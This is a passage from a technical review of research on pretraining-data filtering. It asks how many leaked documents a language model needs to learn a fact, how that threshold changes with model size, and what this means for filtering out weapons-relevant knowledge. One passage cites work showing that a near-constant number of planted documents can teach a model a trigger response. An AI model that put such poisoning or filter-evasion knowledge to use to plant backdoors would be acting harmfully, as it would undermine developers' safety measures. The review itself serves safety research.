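The critical mixing ratio for a set of equally common facts follows the same power law. Facts with equal frequencies become worth storing at about the same model size, which explains the sharp change in uniform data.

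To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and together made up 1% of the training text. For models of several sizes, they found the frequency below which accuracy fell under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152. The formula had predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how fast the loss on web text fell with model size.

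Suppose, in the clock example, that a fact is worth 1 unit per bit for each document per million that states it. The clock fact, stated in 12 documents per million, is then worth 12 units per bit. If a model with 50 million parameters can still gain 20 units per bit from ordinary text, it does better to use its capacity on that text. A model with ten times as many parameters has already stored more of the useful patterns in ordinary text, so its next bit there is worth less. With the measured exponent, the value falls by a factor of 10^1.152, about 14, to 1.4 units. The clock fact is now worth more than that, so the larger model stores it.

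In principle, the larger model could learn the fact from two documents in a corpus of one million. But the theory assumes that training continues until the model has found the best use of its capacity, and a model is very unlikely to reach that point by reading two documents once. In a corpus of ten million documents, a threshold of 1.4 per million means 14 documents, so 12 leaked documents would fall just short and 120 would be far more than enough.

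### A lower count or only a smaller share

In this example, a tenfold larger model with a tenfold larger corpus needs 14 documents where the small one needed 20. The number falls because the exponent is slightly greater than 1. The comparison between the models with 70 million and 410 million parameters suggests a rise instead. The larger model needed about 4.5 times fewer exposures on the same text. If its corpus had also grown almost sixfold, it would have needed about 1.3 times as many exposures as the smaller model to keep the same share of the corpus. Neither calculation is precise enough to show whether the required count falls under compute-optimal training, but both imply that the required share of the corpus falls a good deal.

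On a fixed corpus, an exponent of 1.152 means that doubling the number of parameters cuts the documents needed by slightly more than half, which is close to what Christoph and colleagues measured on Wikipedia. By the same exponent, a model 4.6 times larger would need about a sixth as many documents, but results from the benchmark questions that Bordt and colleagues planted suggest it would need about half as many copies. Gu and colleagues gave their models many more exposures to each fact, so their power law may overstate the effect of size when a fact appears only a few times.

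Gu and colleagues tested real facts using PopQA questions, which they ranked by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered at least 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell with model size according to a power law, but at different rates. They also fitted one line to 30 models and used it to estimate that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The relationship therefore seems to hold for real facts, but it is too loose to predict the threshold for any one fact.

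Based on their results, Gu and colleagues warn that a small proxy model's score on a small part of the corpus may indicate little or nothing about what a larger model will learn from that part. Training the proxy for longer does not solve the problem, as the run with 3,000 exposures shows.

### Features learned in order of utility

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, reach a similar rule by a different route and add an account of what happens during training. They start from the scaling formula for loss. As the amount of data *D* grows without limit, the term *B*/*D*^β disappears but *A*/*N*^α remains, so a small model with unlimited data can still have a higher loss than a large model with limited data. Because the formula may not hold at such extremes, Huang and colleagues treat this only as a reason to look for something small models cannot learn from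 the same mixture.

Their mathematical model learns a mixture of prediction tasks. It compresses each input into *N* numbers and uses them to predict the answer, so *N*, called the *width*, limits how much it can keep. Each task depends on several *features* of the input. If a task makes up a fraction π of the training examples, and learning one of its features removes an error of λ on that task, the feature's *utility* is

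$$u = \pi\lambda$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the best model of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility. Utility depends on both frequency and weight, so a rare feature can outrank a common one if it removes a large enough error.

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of examples and has three features, while a rare task makes up 10% and has one:

| Feature | Frequency π | Weight λ | Utility πλ | In the model of width 2? | In the model of width 3? |
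|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Common task, second | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | Yes | Yes |
| Common task, third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | No | No |
| Rare task, only feature | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | No | Yes |

The model of width two learns nothing about the rare task. Replacing the common task's second feature with the rare one would raise the average loss by 0.54 − 0.20 = 0.34, so more training on the same mixture will not cause this replacement. The model of width three has room for one more feature. The rare feature reduces the average loss more than the common task's third feature would, so the model learns the rare task completely and leaves a small error on the common one.

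The critical width for a rare feature is the smallest *N* at which the *N*th most useful common feature is no more useful than the rare feature. Here, the critical width is three, because the third common feature has a utility of 0.09, which is below the rare feature's 0.20. The frequency needed to learn the rare task also falls with width, from about 23% of the examples at width two to about 5% at width three.

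Huang and colleagues tested the rule by training such models on 32 tasks of different frequencies, and it predicted which features models of each width would learn. Extending training from 100,000 to a million updates did not improve the narrow models' performance on the tasks they had missed. When the researchers also made some tasks more complex than others, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but utility did.

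This is close to the knapsack argument, since both rank what a model learns by how often it appears and how much it reduces the loss. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) also derives benefits of size from limited capacity alone. Its experiments on artificial and natural text support the predicted effect of width. But it keeps part of the model fixed and leaves the case of limited training time to future work, so it does not address how a model retains a rare fact between exposures.

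### How common text overwrites rare lessons

Most training batches contain nothing about a given rare fact, and updates from those batches can weaken what the model has learned about it. Huang and colleagues argue that this interference is weaker in larger models, because they can learn the common tasks well enough that those tasks no longer produce strong updates.

They prove an upper limit on the size of the common tasks' combined update, written *G*:

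$$\lVert G\rVert \le 2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta}$$

Here μ₁ is the highest utility among the common features, and δ is the total utility of the common features that the model has not learned. In the four-feature example, μ₁ is 0.90. If a model of width one learns the best common feature, δ is 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63 and the limit is about 1.5. With width two, δ falls to 0.09 and the limit to about 0.6. If a model of width three learns all three common features, the limit is zero. Once a model predicts the common tasks well, training on them changes it little.

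A single neuron shows what happens when there is no room to spare. Suppose the neuron can point towards a common task or a rare one, and it mostly points towards the common one. An update on the rare task turns it slightly towards that task, and each common-task update turns it back. If η is the size of the step, the fraction of the rare lesson left after *G* common updates (here *G* is a count, not the combined update) is approximately

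$$(1-2\eta)^G$$

With η = 0.01, about 82% of what the model learned from the rare task remains after 10 common updates, and 13% after 100. With a second neuron, each task can have its own, so learning from the rare task can build up. Fading at a constant rate removes old learning more completely than the forgetting curve Chang and colleagues fitted to real language models, so the example describes the mechanism better than the speed.

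Huang and colleagues observed the same contrast in their 32-task models. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 updates and then supplied a large group of examples at once, keeping the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow models lost nearly all of what they learned from each group before the next one, while wider models retained enough for their learning to accumulate across groups.

### Rare rules in OLMo models

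To test the theory on real text, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models of five sizes from scratch, nominally 4 million to 4 billion parameters (actually 7 million to 4.7 billion). Some runs continued for 50,000 batches, or 210 billion tokens. All sizes used the same text, except for planted examples of two artificial tasks.

Each example has three tokens. Huang and colleagues picked 100 ordinary tokens and gave each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the first two tokens stand for numbers, and the third indicates whether the first number is smaller. In the addition task, the third token stands for the sum, with 100 subtracted if the sum is 100 or more. They trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs for each task and tested them on the other half, so a model could do well only by learning the hidden values and the rule.

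The frequency of the planted examples ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, which is about one example in every ten batches. Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models. Their accuracy on unseen pairs also rose, so they had not merely memorised the training examples. On the addition task, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies suddenly generalised after memorising the training pairs.

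Size helped in two ways, depending on frequency. At frequencies from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, Huang and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss on ordinary text had roughly the same loss on the comparison task, but larger models reached those losses with less data. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, about one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, even as they continued to improve on ordinary text. More data of the same kind might let a small model catch up at the higher frequencies, but probably not at the lowest.

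At one example per batch, the larger models also reached a lower loss on the comparison task with the same compute, so their advantage did not depend on training with more of it.

### Spacing at equal frequency

Huang and colleagues found that the spacing of examples affects learning, so frequency and capacity are not the only factors. They planted one comparison example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth, which kept the overall frequency the same in each run. Small gaps gave almost identical results, but larger gaps left the model with a higher loss on the task. When the examples came every 100 batches, larger models retained more of what they had learned.

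This supports the idea that forgetting between exposures limits learning, but the test also changes the number of updates. A model makes one update from 100 examples if they are all in one batch, and 100 updates if they are spread one per batch. Some of the difference may come from having fewer updates. Gu and colleagues found that doubling or halving the batch size made little difference to their results at a fixed mixing ratio. But each of their biographies recurred fairly often, so there may have been no long gaps between exposures.

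Huang and colleagues also looked for interference directly. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they measured the *cosine similarity* between the update from ordinary text and the update that would best improve the task. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model it was almost exactly 0 on average, with a spread of 0.02, so ordinary text hardly moved those neurons along the task's direction. In the 20-million-parameter model it averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, and varied widely between batches.

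Huang and colleagues interpret the swings as random collisions between ordinary text and the task. The swings are the evidence for interference, because a positive average would by itself help the task slightly. This evidence comes from only a small set of neurons in one layer. Together with the test of spacing, it makes interference a plausible part of the explanation, but it does not show how much of the larger models' advantage comes from interference. Huang and colleagues regard interference, capacity and more efficient use of data as complementary explanations.

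### From artificial tasks to single facts

Every planted example in the OLMo tasks teaches the same rule, so a model can combine thousands of different examples. Long-tail facts lack this support. For example, only documents about one village clock can teach a model how many times it strikes. Some hazardous knowledge may be more like the rule, because documents on different cases share the same principles. Other parts may be isolated details, for which the OLMo experiments provide much weaker evidence.

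The planted tasks are also much more common than a leaked fact might be. Even at the lowest frequency, a run of 210 billion tokens contains about 5,000 examples, more than 400 times the dozen documents in the Tarn Wick case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test extreme frequencies, larger models, or models trained on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. Below some frequency, even a very wide model may receive too little information about a fact to learn it.

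Gu and colleagues used biographies, which are closer to isolated facts because knowing one person's birthplace does not help with another's. But the biographies share a simple format and appear equally often in most runs. Web text states some facts more clearly than others, so different facts have different thresholds. Gu and colleagues expect the transition to be less visible in such data, although they argue that an individual fact can still have a threshold.

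Average accuracy can rise smoothly even if a model learns each fact at a sharp threshold. Suppose 100 facts have thresholds spread evenly from 1 to 100 documents, and a model knows a fact only if it appears in at least that many documents. If every fact appears in *n* documents, the model knows *n* of the facts, so its average accuracy rises in a straight line as *n* increases. The gradual curves that Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia questions fit this pattern, but they fit equally well with each fact becoming gradually easier to recall.

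Experiments on real biographies suggest that the number of facts a model learns can still rise steeply with their frequency when wording varies. Gu and colleagues took opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles about 275,000 people, added ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture of these and other text. They then replaced some of the biographical text with short entries giving only a name, birth date and occupation, which raised the frequency of each fact without increasing biographies' share of the mixture. Doubling the frequency roughly quadrupled the number of facts the model learned, and tripling it produced about 20 times as many. The short entries may have been easier to learn from, so the effect of frequency alone could be smaller.

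## Filtering experiments and what they show about leaked text

Filtering experiments come closest to the problem developers face, because the documents left in the data are ones a real classifier missed. But nobody knows exactly how many remain or which facts they state. Most of these experiments also report how a filtered model compares with an unfiltered one, which is easy to confuse with how much the filtered model knows.

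### Removing medicine from educational web pages

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in, while trying to preserve neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained compute-optimal models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared three filters. *Document filtering* drops every page that a classifier labels as medical. *Loss masking* keeps the page but does not train the model to predict its medical tokens. *Token removal* also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never receives them as input.

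A filtered model's *compute slowdown* is how many times more compute it used than an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

Under compute-optimal training, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 5.5 times smaller, with roughly 330 million parameters. For a slowdown of 7,000, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 21 million parameters, a third of the size of the smallest model in the main comparison. The exact value of 7,000 therefore depends on the unfiltered loss curve at sizes below any model in that comparison, but the gap between the two filters is too large for this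 to explain.

After further training to follow instructions, the largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The smaller models have no comparable result because even the unfiltered ones were too weak for their scores to be informative. The claim that filtering works better in larger models is therefore supported only by loss measurements.

Learning a single rare fact barely changes average loss, so a model could have a compute slowdown of 7,000 and still have learned a few facts from pages that the filter missed.

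### A growing slowdown alongside growing knowledge

The compute slowdown compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one, which also changes with scale. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that with compute *C* an unfiltered model reaches a loss of *C*^−0.10 on the filtered subject, while a filtered model reaches *C*^−0.06.

| Compute *C* | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Compute an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered one | Slowdown |
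|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.63 | 0.76 | 16 | 6 |
| 10⁴ | 0.40 | 0.58 | 251 | 40 |
| 10⁶ | 0.25 | 0.44 | 3,981 | 251 |

To find the slowdown, set the unfiltered loss at some smaller compute *C*′ equal to the filtered loss at *C*. This gives *C*′ = *C*^0.6, so

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'} = C^{\,1-0.06/0.10} = C^{0.4}$$

As compute rises from 10² to 10⁴ units, the filter becomes more effective relative to no filter, but the filtered model still learns more about the forbidden subject. The slowdown rises from about 6 to 40, while the filtered model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.58. With 10⁴ units, the filtered model predicts text on the subject as well as an unfiltered model trained with 251 units, up from 16 when it had 10².

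Rathi and Radford report that loss on medical text also falls with scale in models trained on filtered data, but with a smaller exponent than in models trained on unfiltered data.

The slowdown can grow even if the gap in loss stays the same. If the filtered loss in the example were always 0.1 above the unfiltered loss, the slowdown would still rise from about 4 to 9 between 10² and 10⁴, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute. *DETER*, which also used medicine and FineWeb-Edu, found a nearly constant gap in practice. Its document filter removed the most medical pages, which held 20% of the tokens. Filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.39 for a model with 113 million parameters, 1.24 for 224 million, 1.37 for 521 million and 1.27 for 1.03 billion. On this measure, the filter's effect changed little over a ninefold increase in size.

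A filter can block more facts at large scale than at small scale and still leak facts that only the large model learns. Suppose a subject consists of 1,000 facts, and the filter leaves 12 documents about each of ten facts and none about the rest. Without the filter, a small model recalls 300 facts and a large one recalls 900. With it, the small model recalls none, because 12 documents per fact are too few for it, while the large model recalls all ten. The filter kept the small model from learning 300 facts and the large model from learning 890, so it looks more effective at large scale. But testing the small model would not have revealed the ten facts that the large one learned. If those ten are hazardous, the developer needs to know about them, regardless of how many others the filter removed.

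### A widening gap in protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing viral proteins from training data. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids instead of words and learn to fill in hidden ones. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every size trained for the same number of steps on about 315 billion tokens, so differences between sizes cannot come from larger models training for longer. As size increased, the filtered and unfiltered models both improved, but the gap between them grew.

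In one test, a model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein, and its score is the correlation between that ranking and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on viral proteins, the subject the filter was meant to remove, rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and 0.071 for the filtered one. The gap between them widened, but the filtered model still made 36% of the unfiltered model's gain. On other proteins, both models' scores rose by about 0.23.

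This improvement could come from non-viral proteins rather than leaks. The filter used database labels to identify viral proteins, so it probably missed far fewer than a text classifier would. But it left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, and a larger model may learn more from these. Similarly, a larger filtered language model might predict medical articles better because it has learned more chemistry and better English. Falling loss on a filtered subject is therefore not by itself a sign that the filter missed documents.

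Maiwald and colleagues also compared a narrow filter with a broad one. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the entries and raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8% of the entries and raised the loss by 0.161. The broad filter removed 42 times as much data but had only 1.6 times the effect. Most of the increase came from a few groups of viruses. In the largest model that excluded all viral proteins, one family accounted for about three-quarters of it. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

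The same relative trend appears in language models somewhat larger than those in the medical experiments. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compared filtering with two other methods in compute-optimal models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and concluded that filtering scales favourably. In a separate test where only half of the training data had labels, one of the alternatives, which confines a subject to removable parts of the model, suppressed that subject much more than filtering did. A filter can remove only text that someone has identified, but this kind of method can also confine some of what the model learns from unidentified text.

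### What missed medical text did

Rathi and Radford tested how much classification errors matter by randomly flipping some of their best classifier's labels, so that some medical tokens were labeled harmless and some harmless tokens were labeled medical. They repeated this at several error rates, with models of up to 521 million parameters at each. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its labels would raise this to about 19%.

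Filtering became less effective as the error rate rose from its lowest values. Compute slowdown fell sharply at first, then levelled off once the labels were already poor. Doubling the error rate therefore does not necessarily halve a filter's effectiveness, and a small improvement to an accurate classifier may help more than a large improvement to a bad one.

Random errors differ from the errors that real classifiers make. Suppose that 600 documents state the Tarn Wick fact, and a token filter that targets both the name and the number independently misses 10% of the tokens it should filter. With loss masking, the model trains on the word "thirteen" in about 60 documents. With token removal, "Tarn Wick" and "thirteen" must both escape the filter in the same document, which happens in about six. This may be one reason that removal works better than masking.

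Real misses cluster, however, and a filter that does not recognise a forum's slang will probably miss the village's nickname and the number together. Such a blind spot fully exposes some facts and does not affect others, whereas the random flips in the noise experiment leak a little text about every fact. The experiment therefore measures sensitivity to an error rate but does not reproduce the conditions in which a long-tail fact is most likely to leak.

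Rathi and Radford also varied the cut-off, removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters raised loss on both medical and other text, but in large enough models they gave a better trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping knowledge of other subjects. Even a poor classifier could therefore make a useful filter if the developer set it to remove almost anything suspicious. The proposed explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves some of the rest, and a large model learns efficiently enough to recover the other subjects from what is left.

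The same efficiency could make the filter less effective. Suppose 10,000 documents cover a hazardous fact and another 10,000 cover a harmless one, and a strict filter removes 99.9% of the first group and 90% of the second. Ten hazardous documents and 1,000 harmless ones remain. A model with an exposure threshold of 200 documents learns only the harmless fact, as does a larger model with a threshold of 50. A model with a threshold below ten learns both. The strict filter therefore blocks the hazardous fact and spares the harmless one only when the threshold is between ten and 1,000. The experiments on medicine cannot determine the threshold, because they measure average loss over a whole subject.

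### Two filters for weapons-related knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues used only models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are large enough to answer questions about the filtered subject. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of instructional and specialist material. The total is about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the compute-optimal amount. They continued training until the unfiltered model scored 50% on a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology.

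The stronger filter used only the list of technical terms and removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weaker filter also used the list in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, which kept some harmless documents and lowered the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. Both filters were meant to remove too much rather than too little. The filtered models had little of the targeted knowledge, and their general abilities were unaffected.

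A rough calculation suggests that, out of one million documents, the stronger filter may have missed about 760 on the targeted subject. Shilov and colleagues cite a precision of 44% for this approach at a recall of 98%. The filter would remove 84,200 of the million documents in the first phase, and about 37,000 of those would be on the subject, or 98% of all such documents. The estimate assumes that test results carry over to the corpus, which is doubtful because precision varies with how common the targeted documents are. The subject is also broad, and most documents on it would be harmless.

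Low scores after a leak of this kind are still encouraging. They suggest that the text the filter missed was too scattered, too diluted or too loosely related to the test questions to raise the average score much at this model size. The filtered corpora were slightly too small for the planned 550 billion tokens, so the models trained twice on part of the text, including some of the documents the filter missed. The experiment cannot show a trend because it tested only one model size. It also does not match each test question to the missed documents that might answer it, so it does not show whether the few correct answers came from leaks, permitted text or guessing.

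Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. They trained models in pairs, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. They describe the models as medium-sized but don't give the number of parameters. At the cut-off they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on a harmful-knowledge test from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests.

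The reported 33% reduction means that the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance. The filtered model still scored 5.8 points above chance. Documents the filter missed could explain this remaining advantage, but so could general science knowledge or flaws in the questions. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a count of the missed documents.

If the unfiltered model beats guessing by only 8.7 points, there is also little room to detect the effect of a few leaked facts, and no basis for predicting how a much larger model would use the text the filter missed. The filtered dataset was drawn from a larger initial pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. This keeps the comparison fair, but every additional document is another chance for the filter to miss something.

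In a failed experiment that also bears on leakage, they added their most accurate but compute-heavy classifier as a second step after the lighter one. The combined filter did worse than the lighter classifier alone, and the model trained with it scored slightly higher on the harmful-knowledge test than the model trained with no filter. A developer who chose a filter by its score on synthetic documents would have chosen the wrong one.

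### A leakage measure that does not apply to plain filtering

Shilov and colleagues came closer to controlling leaks directly. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Because they knew the language of every story, they could choose what share of the Spanish text to leave unlabelled.

The paper's main subject is an alternative to filtering called selective gradient masking. The model trains on the Spanish text, but labelled Spanish examples may update only a small reserved set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabelled Spanish text may update any parameter. The method works if most of what the model learns from the unlabelled text also ends up in the reserved parameters.

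To measure how much escapes, they trained ordinary models on all the English text plus various amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve that links Spanish loss to the number of Spanish tokens seen. For a model trained with their method, they then read off how many tokens would have produced the same loss in an ordinary model:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

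In one run, a model learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, so its leakage was about 0.007. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The downward trend reflects how well the new method confines knowledge. It isn't evidence that leaks matter less in larger filtered models, and it doesn't measure how much exposure a model needs to learn a fact. The measure, which is different from a filter's leakage rate, equals 1 by definition under plain filtering, because a model trained with 144 million missed Spanish tokens is an ordinary model trained with 144 million Spanish tokens. It would stay at 1 at every size even if larger models learned far more from each token.

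In the 64-million-parameter model, Spanish loss dropped quickly once the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish text. But Spanish is a skill that every Spanish story teaches, much like the planted arithmetic rules in the synthetic experiments, so the drop does not predict what a few documents about one isolated fact would do.

Shilov and colleagues also argue that larger models need more accurate classifiers, because Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of planted documents was enough to teach a trigger response at every model size. This argument can hold even if larger models don't learn from fewer documents. If 250 documents are enough and a corpus contains 25,000 hazardous ones, the filter must miss fewer than 1% of them. In a corpus ten times larger with ten times as many hazardous documents, it must miss fewer than 0.1%. The trigger experiment did not test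 whether the number of documents needed to learn a fact also stays constant as the corpus grows, so the argument may not apply to facts.

A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. One filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, while another also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Biology loss was higher under the broader filter, so the model must have learned some biology from the additional articles, directly or through related material, despite their other labels. Document filters leak in this way in practice, but the test covered only one model size.

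### How little text restores the loss

If a filtered model needs only a little further training to learn the filtered subject, a small amount of leaked text might be enough to teach it. *DETER* measured how much medical text it takes to undo document filtering after pretraining. Each filtered model was trained further on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, until its loss on other PubMed articles matched the unfiltered model's.

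| Parameters | PubMed tokens needed | At 1,000 tokens per document |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 130 documents |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 120 documents |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 120 documents |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 100 documents |

The largest model recovered the performance it had lost to filtering after training on text equal to about 0.0005% of its pretraining data. As model size increased ninefold, the amount of text needed fell by roughly a quarter, while the filter's effect on medical questions stayed nearly constant. This is consistent with larger models learning slightly more from each document, but the decline is small and comes from one pretraining run at each size.

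Only the filtered model had further training on PubMed, which gave it an advantage in learning the format, vocabulary and style of such articles. Those regularities appear in every article, so learning them reduces the loss on all of them. A model can therefore catch up on average loss while still lacking most of the facts. The result does not show that 100 documents can replace the medical knowledge in the removed fifth of the corpus.

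Tests of knowledge give very different results. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues remained substantially resistant to further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text. That is about 3,000 times as much text as the largest model in *DETER* needed to regain its loss. The studies differ in subject, model size and training method, so the ratio is only a rough comparison, but a difference this large is hard to explain unless the two tests measure different things.

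The figure of 100 documents also can't be used as the number of leaked documents a model needs to see during pretraining to learn the material. The extra training is concentrated and comes last, whereas leaked documents are spread among millions of unrelated ones.

In the protein experiments, larger models needed more text than smaller ones to recover from filtering, although Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need less. The larger models improved faster with each step of further training, but filtering had also put them further behind their unfiltered counterparts. The amount of text a model needs to recover depends on the size of that gap as well as on how much the model gains from each example, so it is a poor measure of how many documents the model needs to learn one fact.

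### When more compute changes which filter is best

Developers also filter for quality, removing spam, broken pages and repetitive text so that a model learns more from the same compute. A small training run can lead them to the wrong choice about this filtering. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times, and measured loss on cleaner collections of text.

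For a model with 15 million parameters, four of the five filters beat the unfiltered sample however long training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filters, and sooner in larger models. A developer who tested only the small model would have filtered the data and made the large model worse.

The researchers then added deliberately bad text, including web pages with the words in random order. This made the smallest model worse, but the 330-million-parameter model, after enough training, did better with most amounts of shuffled text than without any. Mohri and colleagues point out that even a scrambled sentence about France keeps "France" and "Paris" close together. The larger model could apparently use such associations without becoming worse at predicting text in normal word order.

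Documents that escape a hazard filter may be badly written, machine-translated or garbled. The full model may learn from such text even when a proxy model can't. For example, a garbled page containing "Tarn Wick", "noon" and "thirteen" might count as an exposure only for the full model.

The strictest quality filter left only about 14 million tokens, which the models had to repeat many more times than the full sample, so part of the reversal comes from running out of text. The experiment measured general loss and did not test whether a model had learned a particular fact. Developers can accept a higher general loss in return for removing dangerous text, so finding that training without a filter gives the best general performance does not mean that hazard filters stop working. The experiment does show that the ranking of two filters at one model size can reverse at another, and that large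 models can learn from text that small ones cannot use. If developers respond by loosening their quality filters, hazard filters will have to deal with more informal and broken text, which they handle worst.

### Varying the leak and the model size together

No published experiment appears to have varied both the number of leaked documents and the size of the model on hazardous facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which appeared in August, still lists it as unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models need more extensive filtering. The existing studies each cover part of the problem:

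| Study | Subject removed | Model sizes | Variation in what the filter left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Random label errors and several cut-offs, up to 521 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish | 8 million to 64 million | Known shares of missed text |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | Four filters of different breadth |
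| *DETER* | Medicine | 113 million to 1.03 billion | No systematic variation in classifier quality |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-related biology | 6.9 billion | Two filters |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons-related science | One undisclosed size | Several filters and cut-offs |

The two studies that used weapons-related tests each report results for only one model size. The studies that vary both model size and the amount of leaked text use stand-in topics and measure average loss, so they don't show how many documents a model must see to learn a single fact. Experiments with planted facts come closer to showing this.

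*No Safe Dose* (2026) compares image models with 1.2 billion and 3.6 billion parameters, trained on data with either no images labelled unsafe or 1.2% unsafe images. More broadly, it finds that removing every labelled image does not bring unsafe output to zero. After one filter, 16.6% of outputs were still unsafe, and a stricter filter lowered this to 13.6%. Cutting the original pool to the same size gave 15.3%, so less than two points of the improvement came from the stricter selection. Missed images are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. An image model can perhaps combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture, but a language model cannot combine harmless facts to work out something like how many times one village clock strikes.

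Cost is a likely reason that the direct experiment has not been done. Both Rathi and Radford and Shilov and colleagues used stand-in topics because their models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge. Testing three model sizes at four levels of leakage would take 12 pretraining runs, and even the smallest model would have to be large enough to score above the floor when trained on unfiltered data. Otherwise, if it showed no knowledge at any level of leakage, there would again be two possible explanations.

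## What leaked weapons-relevant documents imply for larger models

No one has varied both the leak and the model size in one experiment, so developers have to combine results from separate experiments to estimate what a large model would learn from leaked documents. Compared with a smaller proxy model, the full model may need fewer exposures to learn a fact, and its larger corpus may contain more leaked documents that state it. Either difference could lead the full model to learn something that the proxy missed.

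### More documents or a lower threshold

Suppose a proxy model has 1 billion parameters and is trained on 20 billion tokens, while the full model has 500 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Both get 20 tokens per parameter, and both corpora are random samples from the same source, cleaned by the same filter. If two documents that state a hazardous fact remain in the proxy's corpus, the full corpus, which is 500 times larger, should contain about 1,000. If both models need 100 exposures to learn the fact, only the full model learns it. Interference from the extra text would have to raise the full model's threshold tenfold to prevent this.

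That growth stops once the developer has collected every relevant document. Suppose only ten documents state the fact, and all ten get past the filter into the full corpus. A random sample one five-hundredth the size has a 98% chance of containing none of them. The full model gets ten exposures in a single pass, so with a threshold of 100 it does not learn the fact either. It can learn the fact only if its threshold is much lower than the proxy's.

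The benchmark questions that Bordt and colleagues planted give a rough idea of how much lower the threshold might be for a larger model. A model 13 times larger needed about a third as many copies. If that rate held for a model 500 times larger, a threshold of 100 would fall to about 7. If growth beyond 13 times made no further difference, the threshold would stay at about 33.

| Residual documents in the full corpus | Threshold stays at 100 | Threshold falls to 33 | Threshold falls to 7 |
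|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| 50 | Not learned | Learned | Learned |
| 10 | Not learned | Not learned | Learned |

The leakage rate helps show which row applies. At a rate of 2%, 1,000 residual documents imply about 50,000 before filtering, so the fact wasn't rare. If only ten documents stated a fact, the filter would usually remove all of them. There is an 18% chance that at least one gets through, and less than a one in a thousand chance that three or more do.

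These figures assume that a filter misses each document independently, but real misses cluster, so all ten may get through together. A lower exposure threshold therefore matters most for rare facts in documents that a filter tends to miss, and corpus growth for facts that were already common.

### One document, many exposures

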